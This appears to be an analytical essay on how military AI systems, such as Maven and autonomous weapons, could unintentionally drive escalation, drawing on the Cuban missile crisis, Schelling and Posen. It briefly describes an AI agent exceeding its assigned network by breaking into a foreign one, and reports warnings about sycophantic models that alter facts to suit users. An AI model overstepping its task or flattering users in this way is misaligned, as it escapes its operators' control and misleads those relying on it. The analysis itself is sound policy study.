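# AI systems as unintended actors in military escalation decisions

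## Escalation, command and the military use of AI

Military escalation occurs when a dispute between states, or a limited war, grows more violent or spreads. People normally take the steps that lead to it. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, write intelligence reports, steer weapons and probe computer networks. An error in any of these uses can change what people do next, even though nobody gave the software a role in deciding whether to escalate.

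Suppose a navy is enforcing an embargo during a regional war. An analyst on shore uses a program to search cargo records, and the program wrongly lists missile parts aboard a merchant ship from a third country. The report reaches the fleet, a commander sends a boarding party, and a sailor on the merchant ship dies in the scuffle. The third country, which had stayed out of the war, now sends warships to escort its merchant vessels, and the embargo has become a confrontation between two navies. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays an account of a real near miss that began in much the same way.

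### When a conflict escalates

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 report by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A party treats crossing such a threshold as changing the nature of the conflict. An increase in violence is therefore not always escalation. Another night of bombing the same kind of target may cross no threshold, but the first bombing of a capital city or the first movement of troops across a neutral border very likely will.

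Escalation thresholds are subjective, so one side may not see where the other's lie. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Sometimes a government does not know its own threshold. For example, RAND doubted that US leaders could predict how they would respond to the deliberate destruction of American satellites. Declared policy gives some guidance. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States reserve the option of using them first.

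That comparison comes from a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper on military AI and nuclear risk by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They divide escalation into the usual three kinds. Deliberate escalation is what a state intends. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state's actions escalate the conflict in a way it did not anticipate, probably by crossing a rival's threshold. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised actions.

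Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare. Its leaders hoped to strangle the British economy and accepted the risk that neutral states would object, though the United States entered the war much sooner than they had expected. The standard example of inadvertent escalation is Korea in 1950. Officials in Washington considered whether advancing into North Korea would bring China into the war, and dismissed the possibility. China sent its army, and the fighting went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that United Nations forces had provoked Beijing by approaching the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, but later research in Chinese records put the threshold at the 38th parallel, far to the south. An accident helped to start the bombing of cities in 1940, when a small force of German aircraft hit London by mistake on 24 August.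 The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Each kind of escalation requires a different remedy. A threat of retaliation may stop a government that is weighing whether to escalate, but it has no effect on one that does not realise it faces that choice. That government needs to learn where the other side's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, trained operators and clear orders. The remedies can also conflict, because measures meant to deter an enemy can make accidents more likely.

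Real episodes often combine more than one kind of escalation. RAND observes that deliberate escalation in response to a false report resembles accidental escalation, as in the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964. Two American destroyers fought for hours against what their crews believed were North Vietnamese attacks, but no attacks took place. The United States responded with air strikes on naval facilities, and within days Congress authorised the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam. The imaginary boarding is similar because the cargo report was wrong, but the commander meant to give the order, and nobody foresaw what the third country would do.

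The Center for a New American Security in Washington argued in a commentary (CNAS, 2024) that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, and leaders often hold back, as American officials did in 1962 when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane over Cuba. This is a good reason not to treat every false alarm as a war narrowly avoided, but it is less reassuring about decisions that leaders authorise on wrong information. Restraint is also easier under crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will.

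### Who may order force

A chain of command is the line of people through whom authority to use force formally passes down. In the United States it runs from the president to the defence secretary and then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for a region such as the Middle East or a function such as cyber operations. It then continues to task forces, ships and squads. The country's most senior officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advises the president but commands no forces.

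Orders become more specific as they move down the chain of command. A president approves an embargo, a regional commander assigns ships to it, and a captain chooses when to board. Political leaders keep some decisions for themselves, above all the use of nuclear weapons. Information moves up the chain, and what reaches the top is usually a summary of other summaries. Software can therefore affect orders even if it has no place in the chain of command.

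Rules of engagement are the standing instructions on when, where and against whom a force may use violence, and how much. They might forbid fire across a border, or require a senior commander's approval before a boarding. They also leave many decisions to the judgement of the person on the spot. American rules preserve a commander's right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent without first asking permission. An officer may have only seconds to judge, from what a screen shows, whether an approaching drone demonstrates hostile intent.

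RAND lists rules of engagement among the protections against accidental escalation, but even with these rules, units can act in ways their leaders do not intend. Units may misunderstand or disregard their orders, and sometimes they follow procedures their leaders do not know about, as some American forces did during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Four kinds of system

Warning and analysis software turns sensor data into alerts, labels and rankings. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. The user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders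 the attack in the same program. Specialists call such software a decision-support system, meaning that it gives people assessments, predictions or options but does not itself act.

Language models are AI models trained on text that answer questions, write reports and can direct other software. Staff officers use them for advice and drafting. Within Maven, a language model can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action in ordinary prose. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, stress that these models predict likely text, so they can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. A second analyst can inspect the image under a yellow box, but may have nothing comparable to check for a paragraph in a report.

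An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles this way, because a crew would react too slowly. People still decide whether and where to switch the weapon on, but they do so before they know what will come into range.

AI agents are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer or a network. An agent told to test a network for weaknesses might scan it, write an attack program, read the result and choose its next move. No person approves each step unless the operators have arranged for that. An agent's options depend on what it can reach, which its operators may not fully know, whereas the designers of a naval gun know roughly everything it can do.

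Erskine and Miller see two broad ways AI could lead a state into war. In automated self-defence, machines take the action themselves, for instance when uncrewed vessels react to one another or a program responds to a cyberattack. In decision support, people still make the final decision but rely on a machine's prediction or recommendation. Products do not stay in one category. Maven, for example, began with image recognition and now includes language models and a tool for building assistants.

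### How far armed forces have adopted AI

The United States has published the most about its plans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum that officials call the AI Acceleration Strategy. It directs the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It also set up seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

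Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", the danger that a model might not behave as its makers intend. These instructions do not by themselves show what units have in service.

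CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system. In earlier exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and staffing, and CSIS gives no error rate with them. Its estimate of roughly 80,000 users is uncertain because it extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's own claim about growth.

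By September 2026, every US combatant command was using Maven, and officials were extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June, with clearance for classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. In the US Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the official in charge of the training plan said the army was fielding Maven so fast that instruction had to catch up. The planned operator course lasts eight hours.

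Wide access does not prove deep or uniform use. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) cites sources who said the department had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. Schuler relays CNN's reporting that different military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no common standard for verifying the systems' outputs.

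The main step on autonomous weapons and drones, a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, is still a plan. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and it would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It needs legislation from Congress and has a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is to work out how operators and manufacturers can adapt equipment together. Each armed service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

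China's programmes are secret, so outsiders rely on procurement records, military journals and the army's newspaper. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was using the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training, and had sought servers able to run them for a command system. The committees' chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese AI in the United States, so they have a reason to draw strong conclusions from the records. A request for servers also shows only what a unit wanted to buy. China appears to trail the United States overall, though an analyst in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) thought it might lead in AI for drone swarms.

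Chinese officers disagree in print about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, has long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects it may no longer be able to keep that promise. In June the newspaper warned of models that alter facts to match a user's biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Two months later a major general argued in a leading military journal for automating decisions in real time with AI, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. By November writers in PLA Daily complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts quoted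 in DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

Russia's projects include Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Most of the American and Chinese systems described here, by contrast, serve conventional forces.

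## What makes an AI system an unintended actor

Nobody gave the cargo program in the imaginary embargo a say in whether to confront a third country. It held no rank and issued no orders, but without its false entry the boarding party would have stayed on its own ship. A system in this position is an unintended actor. Three conditions define the role:

- The system's output changes an act that another state could read as escalation.
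- A different output, of a kind the system could plausibly have produced, would have changed that act.
- Nobody with authority over such acts decided that the system should have this effect.

Escalation thresholds are subjective, so a government may see nothing unusual in its own act. The act can be as small as boarding a ship or shooting at a drone. An AI system's output may cause the act, prevent it, make it happen sooner or make it larger. "Output" means anything the system delivers, such as a sentence, a label, a missile launch or a command to another computer. It also includes giving no answer when people were relying on one.

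Investigators can judge whether an output changed an act by comparing what happened with what people would have done had the system produced something else. For the cargo program, that might be a correct list or a note that the records were unclear. If the commander had already decided to board every ship on that route, the false entry made no difference. In many cases, an output will make an act more or less likely without fully determining it. If the commander would have sent the party nine times in ten after the false entry and one time in ten after a correct one, the false entry raised the chance of a boarding by 80 percentage points. Nobody can measure real influence this precisely, but investigators can ask what other evidence the commander had and whether it would have been enough to prompt the boarding.

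Authority is harder to define, because somebody always decides to buy or install a system. Here it means the right to order or forbid the act in question. An official who gives analysts access to a program has decided that they may use it, but not that its reading of a cargo list should send armed sailors onto a foreign ship. Even when a system has an official role, that role covers only particular tasks. A captain who lets a radar program warn the crew of incoming missiles has not decided that it should also alarm them about a flock of geese. If it does, and the crew fires on someone as a result, the program is an unintended actor despite its official role.

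Such a system can contribute to deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation.

### Formal authority and actual influence

A chain of command shows formal authority but not actual influence, which is how far an act depends on what a person or machine contributed. Erskine and Miller worry that a president may keep the sole right to order a nuclear strike and still end up "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that nobody in the room can check. They add that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, each of which may use its own AI. A president could receive competing machine assessments, or one recommendation blended from several, and would struggle to tell which output had mattered.

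Leaders can also deliberately give a machine a formal role, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if the country's leadership was dead. Such a machine is dangerous in a different way, but it is not an unintended actor as long as it works as planned.

People created the same gap between authority and influence long before computers did, and the Cuban missile crisis gives a human baseline.

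### Cuba, 27 October 1962

Five days before the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Moscow sent orders to General Issa Pliyev, its commander in Cuba, code-named PAVLOV. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) ordered him to repel an American landing with all Soviet units except the ballistic missiles and the nuclear warheads. According to HistoryNet, air-defence crews had orders to hold their fire unless attacked, though some officers thought they could shoot if they sensed an attack coming.

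On the morning of 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane spent more than an hour over Cuba. Two of Pliyev's deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, watched it on a screen in Havana. They believed an invasion was imminent and feared the plane would escape with pictures of their positions. They telephoned Pliyev twice but couldn't reach him. "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves," Grechko said, and a missile crew shot down the plane, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

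In Washington, President Kennedy took this for a decision by the Soviet leadership and asked, "this is much of an escalation by them, isn't it?" He had already agreed to a plan to destroy any missile site that shot down a U-2. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), General Maxwell Taylor urged an air attack on the site for the next day, and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara called an invasion almost inevitable. Kennedy chose to wait for Moscow's reply to his latest offer.

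Whether the two generals disobeyed orders is less clear than many retellings suggest. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the shootdown as "against standing orders". But a Soviet colonel who tracked the plane recalled that the authorisation to fire was not clear. The next day, 28 October, Malinovsky told Pliyev only that the shooting had been "too hasty", which sounds more like a complaint about judgement than a charge of disobedience. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, wrote that same day as if the Cubans had fired: "You shot down one such plane yesterday". Castro (1962), in *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*, defended Cuba's air-defence measures by arguing that the flights had become dangerous. By the evening of 28 October, Moscow had made its orders clear. Malinovsky referred to an order not to use the anti-aircraft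 missiles at all, and he also grounded the fighters.

On the night of the shootdown, a Soviet submarine captain came close to launching a nuclear torpedo. His submarine, B-59, was one of four that had sailed for Cuba with one such torpedo each, and American forces hunted it until it had to surface to recharge its batteries. In the familiar account, which Leys repeats in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, the officers had heard nothing from Moscow for two days, the temperature aboard had reached 45°C, and they mistook American practice depth charges for an attack. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped the launch by refusing the consent that Soviet rules required.

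The submariners' own accounts conflict. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, threatened to fire while the submarine was still submerged, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a different account in an interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). He said that B-59 had already surfaced when Savitsky, startled by the American ships and aircraft, believed that war had begun and ordered a dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the way down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still up there, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called the captain back,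 and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Ketov's account does not include a formal veto, and Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, not B-59's second-in-command. Peace News, however, maintains that Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers to fire. In his only known public statement, in 1997, Arkhipov left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo directly. Orlov and Ketov agree that Savitsky wanted to use the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped change his mind.

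The captain's formal authority is also uncertain. Leys writes that the submarine had advance permission to use its nuclear weapon without asking the Kremlin. On 27 October Malinovsky forbade nuclear use without orders from Moscow, but the ban went to Pliyev and listed missiles, cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and aircraft. It did not mention torpedoes, though that does not prove that captains could fire them. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted in December, so Moscow had little chance to correct whatever had gone wrong.

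If a program had fired at the U-2 under the same orders, it would have met all three conditions. The fair comparison for AI is therefore with officers who sometimes stretch their orders under pressure, not with a perfectly obedient force. But Grechko and Garbuz knew the decision belonged to someone else and tried twice to reach him, which a program will do only if its designers have provided for it.

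### Four routes to influence

An AI system can change an escalatory act by shaping what people believe, as the cargo program did, even if the system doesn't belong to the force that acts. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes forged videos in which a commander appears to order an attack. The forger intends the attack but has no authority over the troops who obey the order.

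Other systems use force themselves. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, searches for radar emissions and dives into their source without further instructions. Erskine and Miller relay a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which two states' autonomous underwater vehicles start a war, partly because one vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot. A human crew would probably understand the shot as a chance to turn back.

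A system can also exceed the limits of its assigned task. An AI agent told to test its own side's network might follow a connection into a foreign network and break in. Nobody chose to let the agent do this, which distinguishes it from the automatic "hack-back" that Deeks and colleagues expected states to build, in which a defence program disables the computers attacking it. A government that installs such a program has chosen to let it strike outside the government's own network.

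Finally, a system that a force depends on can affect decisions when its output stops, either because it fails or because its supplier withdraws it. A commander who suddenly loses the software that tracks enemy aircraft may pull back, or may fire early for fear of an undetected attack.

One incident can involve several routes. If the agent breaks into another country's network, that country's software may label the intrusion as preparation for an attack, and its leaders may believe the label.

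Erskine and Miller's division between automated self-defence and decision support covers the first two routes well. It builds on the work of Deeks and colleagues, who separated machine learning that informs a state's self-defence from machine learning that carries it out. Both pairs of categories describe tasks that a state gives to a machine, so they leave out an agent that leaves its assigned network and a system that has stopped working. Erskine and Miller do discuss dependence on technology companies, which they think challenges the state's monopoly on the use of force, but they treat it as background rather than as a separate route to war.

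They also focus on national leaders deciding whether to go to war. The boarding and the U-2 shootdown happened well below that level, and each changed the choices leaders then faced. But their division also includes systems that a government has knowingly given the power to start a fight, which the definition of an unintended actor excludes.

### Hard cases

An army lays mines along a border on its commander's orders, and a foreign patrol walks into them. The neighbouring state may well see this as an escalation, but the mines are not unintended actors, because the commander wanted them to stop whoever crossed. A sea mine that breaks its mooring and sinks a neutral ship does meet all three conditions, so older machines without AI could also be unintended actors. But a mine can only explode or not explode, while a language model can produce so many different reports that no commander could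 decide in advance what effect each one should have.

Suppose a warning system correctly reports an attack, and the government rightly sends its bombers into the air. The system's influence was intended, because leaders built it for this purpose. Now suppose the same warning comes from a chatbot that a staff officer was using to tidy up a briefing. The chatbot is an unintended actor because nobody had decided that its output should influence the decision, even though the warning was correct and following it was wise.

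Governments may lawfully let a ship's missile defence fire automatically at missiles that come within a set distance. Granting authority in advance for stated conditions is called pre-delegation. The system does what its commanders decided it should do when it shoots down an attacking missile, but not when it hits an airliner, even if they knew that such errors were possible, because accepting a risk is different from choosing the result. Paul Scharre, a weapons analyst whom Leys quotes, raises a harder case, in which the weapon hits a legitimate target when its operator did not want a fight. Whether the system did what its commanders decided then depends on how the authorisation was worded. If the authorisation covered any missile within that distance, the fault lies with the people who wrote it so broadly.

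A company may deliberately switch off a service that an army is using in an offensive, even though the company's managers have no authority over the offensive. If the army halts because it has lost the service, the case meets the conditions for an unintended actor, although the managers made the decision and only used the system to carry it out. The case does not meet the conditions if the army has a backup and keeps advancing, or if the army's own government ordered the shutdown to stop the advance.

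### The objection that people always decide

One could object to the whole idea on the grounds that AI is only a tool. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI system has no intentions of its own.
2. Only something with intentions can be an actor.
3. Whenever armed forces use AI, a person decides to use it and a person decides on the act that follows.

It follows that people alone escalate conflicts, and that talk of AI as an actor is a mistake.

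We can accept the first premise, since Erskine and Miller themselves insist that language models only appear to deliberate and exercise judgement. The second premise is about vocabulary, because none of the three conditions involves intentions. Anyone who prefers to reserve "actor" for people can say "unintended cause" instead, without changing how any case above is classified.

The third premise is false for a weapon that picks its own targets after activation, and for an agent whose steps nobody reviews. It is true where a human in the loop must approve each act, but the conclusion still does not follow. The commander in the embargo decided to board a ship carrying missile parts, but there was no such ship. The commander believed there was because of the program. Holding the senior position also does not make someone the person who decided. Pliyev commanded every Soviet missile crew in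 Cuba, but it would be strange to say that he decided to shoot down the U-2.

The objection is stronger on responsibility. Erskine and Miller warn that attributing agency to machines could let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". But calling a system an unintended actor means that somebody with authority failed to decide how much influence it should have, and that person may well be to blame. Leaders can make that decision later, as Moscow did when it told its crews in Cuba to stop firing, though they can also decide badly and knowingly give an unreliable system too much power.

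## Why states in a crisis strike or climb without wanting war

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war in October 1962. Yet on the 27th, Kennedy's advisers were discussing an air attack for the next day, and a submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo because he thought war had already begun. Strategists had been asking since the 1950s how governments that prefer peace can still end up fighting. Their answers help show which machine errors matter in a crisis and why some technical improvements are dangerous too.

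### Fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war neither wanted. The chapter version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

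A few numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose a government counts the cost of peace as 0. War costs it c1 if it strikes first and a larger amount, c2, if the other side does. It believes the other side will strike with probability p. The expected cost of waiting is then

p × c2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p × c2

Striking now costs c1, whatever the other side was planning. Striking therefore looks better when p × c2 is greater than c1, or

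p > c1 / c2

If c1 is 60 and c2 is 100, the threshold is 0.6. A government that puts the chance of being struck at 40 per cent will wait, because waiting has an expected loss of 40 and striking has a loss of 60. If it then acquires missiles accurate enough to destroy many of its rival's weapons on the ground, and this lowers c1 to 30, the threshold drops to 0.3. With the same 40 per cent estimate, the government now does better by striking, though neither side has become more hostile.

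The rival can make the same calculation, so each government's fear can increase the other's. Suppose both governments have the lower threshold of 0.3 and each puts the chance of being struck at 0.25. Both wait. Then a false intelligence report raises one government's estimate to 0.35, and it begins to prepare an attack. Its rival notices, raises its own estimate far above 0.3 and prepares to strike first. The first government's fear, which began with an error, is now justified. If the threshold had been 0.6, the same false report would not have given either government a reason to attack.

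Schelling's own model also allows for both sides attacking at once. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With these values, a player does better to attack when the other's chance of attacking exceeds 50 per cent. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, each can see that the other still prefers peace, so neither chooses to attack. If one player's chance rises to 80 per cent, both attack. Schelling had expected mutual suspicion to make war steadily more likely, but between fully informed and rational players the effect was all or nothing.

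Fear can build gradually if it affects people's nerves or how they set their instruments. Schelling imagined a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull. For a given budget, operators who require less evidence before reacting will miss fewer bombers but respond to more seagulls. A frightened government will accept more false alarms, which makes it more dangerous to its rival and gives the rival reason to make its own system more sensitive.

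Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 5 percentage points plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances rise from 5 per cent to 7.5, then 8.75, and settle at 10. If each side instead adds 85 per cent of the other's chance, because it has less time to check what it sees, both settle at about 33 per cent. That is above the lower threshold of 30 per cent, so the risk of a mistaken attack is now high enough to be a reason for a deliberate one.

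The model includes only one kind of war, whereas most crises move through boardings, shootdowns and raids. It also treats waiting as passive, though a government that waits can telephone its rival, disperse its bombers or check a report. Some leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of p, for reasons of law or conscience. Nobody knows what p is, either. The model is useful for seeing which way a change pushes a government, but not for predicting what that government will do.

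Nuclear strategists concluded that states are safest when striking first gains almost nothing. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have one, even the side that strikes first will suffer terribly. If the harm from striking first (c1) is 95 and the harm from being struck first (c2) is 100, a government would need to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and on moving trucks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

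### Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces

A government can damage this arrangement without touching its own nuclear weapons. Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". He was writing about NATO's northern flank, where the Soviet navy planned to protect its missile submarines in the Barents Sea, close to their bases on the Kola Peninsula. The US Navy planned to send attack submarines in after them while the war was still conventional.

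In the interview *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen tells Filipoff that such attacks on Soviet submarines would have turned the conventional phase of the war into the first phase of a counterforce attack, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Even if the Americans were mainly trying to protect their convoys, Soviet leaders would have seen their means of retaliation disappearing one submarine at a time. Posen feared they might use a nuclear weapon to warn the United States off.

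In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from Posen's later book on the subject. One is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. The hunt for Soviet submarines is an example if its purpose was to keep the Atlantic open. Another is the fog of war, the confusion that makes a campaign hard to control and an enemy's purpose hard to read. If a missile submarine stopped answering, Moscow might not have known whether the cause was an accident, an overeager enemy captain or the start of a planned campaign.

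The remaining cause is offensive doctrine, the preference of many armed forces for attack. American crews could find Soviet missile submarines much more easily by trailing them as they left port than by searching for them later. Posen therefore expected the navy to ask for a surge into the Barents Sea during a crisis, before the fighting began. The surge would have sped up the crisis and, he thought, might have caused "an entirely unnecessary war".

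The strategy's advocates made a serious case that threatening the submarines would make Moscow more reluctant to attack and would keep Soviet attack submarines at home on guard duty. Posen replied that the existence of the American submarines would be enough to keep them there. He would have relied on NATO's barriers between the Kola bases and the Atlantic shipping lanes, and held the offensive in reserve.

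Posen knows of no thorough study of the Soviet archives that could settle whether the strategy helped deterrence, and the war was never fought, so his case is an argument about how leaders would probably have reacted. China's entry into the Korean War is stronger evidence that governments cross thresholds they have misjudged, though it didn't involve a threat to nuclear forces.

The geography still matters. SIPRI notes that NATO's Nordic enlargement and new defence agreements have increased the American presence near Russia's submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula. Van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs (2023), in *Pathways to Disaster*, applied a version of Posen's mechanisms to Russia and found evidence for all of them. They added entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. Russia's Iskander launchers, for example, can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and SIPRI notes that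 American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy that attacks such a system for conventional reasons may appear to be preparing for nuclear war.

### Risks that governments run on purpose

Governments also create danger deliberately, because it can help them in bargaining. If a state threatens to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, its rival probably won't believe it, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state does something that may lead to war even if both sides try to prevent it, such as sending troops into a contested area, and this risk gives the rival a reason to give way.

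Schelling compared brinkmanship to two people in a rowing boat. One of them can't credibly threaten to drown them both, but he can rock the boat. *The Strategy of Conflict* describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down and on which anyone may slip. A threatener might expose both sides to a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week that the other refuses to comply. The risk is nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 23 per cent after half a year, so the threatener needs the other side to comply quickly. Schelling thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

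A risk of war puts pressure on an opponent only if the opponent notices it and believes that backing down will reduce it. Schelling's purest example is a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and may start a war. Its owner tells the enemy the odds and promises that the wheel will stop once the enemy complies. A hidden fault in a military program may also start a war, but neither government knows the odds and a concession doesn't remove the fault, so it adds danger without giving either side leverage.

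Undetected software faults also lead governments that are taking risks on purpose to underestimate the danger. Suppose a leader chooses a confrontation with a 1 per cent weekly risk of war, and these faults add another 2 percentage points. Over ten weeks, the leader believes the risk is about 10 per cent when it is about 26. A first month without war won't reveal the mistake, because that outcome is likely at either level of risk. Schelling similarly argued that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned nothing about whether it is safe.

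A risk can deter even if nobody planned it. Schelling suggested that Soviet leaders who saw American forces go on alert whenever tension rose might worry about accidents and behave more cautiously, even if nobody in Washington had intended the alert as a threat. Unreliable AI could have the same effect if both sides knew it was unreliable and it became more dangerous as a crisis grew. A government would find this hard to exploit because it would have to advertise the weakness of its own forces.

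Schelling saw one advantage in making a threat automatic: the enemy has less reason to test whether the threatener will carry it out. Researchers have since examined that idea in experiments on automated nuclear threats.

### How AI changes the pressures

The most familiar worry is speed. SIPRI argues that AI in conventional forces can shorten the time for decisions even if no government puts it into nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how a government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may adopt launch on warning (firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive) or pre-delegate authority to local commanders. Speed leaves less time to check a report or call the other capital, so someone is more likely to act on a mistaken estimate of p. The problem is worse for neighbours such as India and Pakistan,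 whose missiles have a short distance to fly.

Better tracking of hidden forces changes how much each side expects to lose. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers while software combines their pictures with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report passing submarines. A state that can find its rival's weapons expects less retaliation, so its c1 falls. The rival expects to lose more if it waits, so its c2 rises. If the rival's c2 rises from 100 to 150 while its c1 stays at 60, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The rival also has more reason to fear an attack.

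Horowitz doubts that tracking will soon work well enough for a disarming strike. An attacker would need to follow every launcher at once across a large country, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily send messages through water, and even a narrow passage would need very many sensors. Submarines will therefore probably remain hard to find, but this may not reassure the government that owns them. Johnson argues that inadvertent escalation depends less on whether a disarming strike would work than on whether the other side believes it would.

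A tracking program can therefore weaken crisis stability before it has found anything. This does not make it an unintended actor, because the rival is reacting to what it thinks the program can do, not to the program's output. The program becomes one if, for example, it mislabels a missile submarine as an attack submarine during a hunt for convoy raiders, and a captain sinks it. The enemy would then have lost part of its nuclear forces, although nobody had decided to start destroying them.

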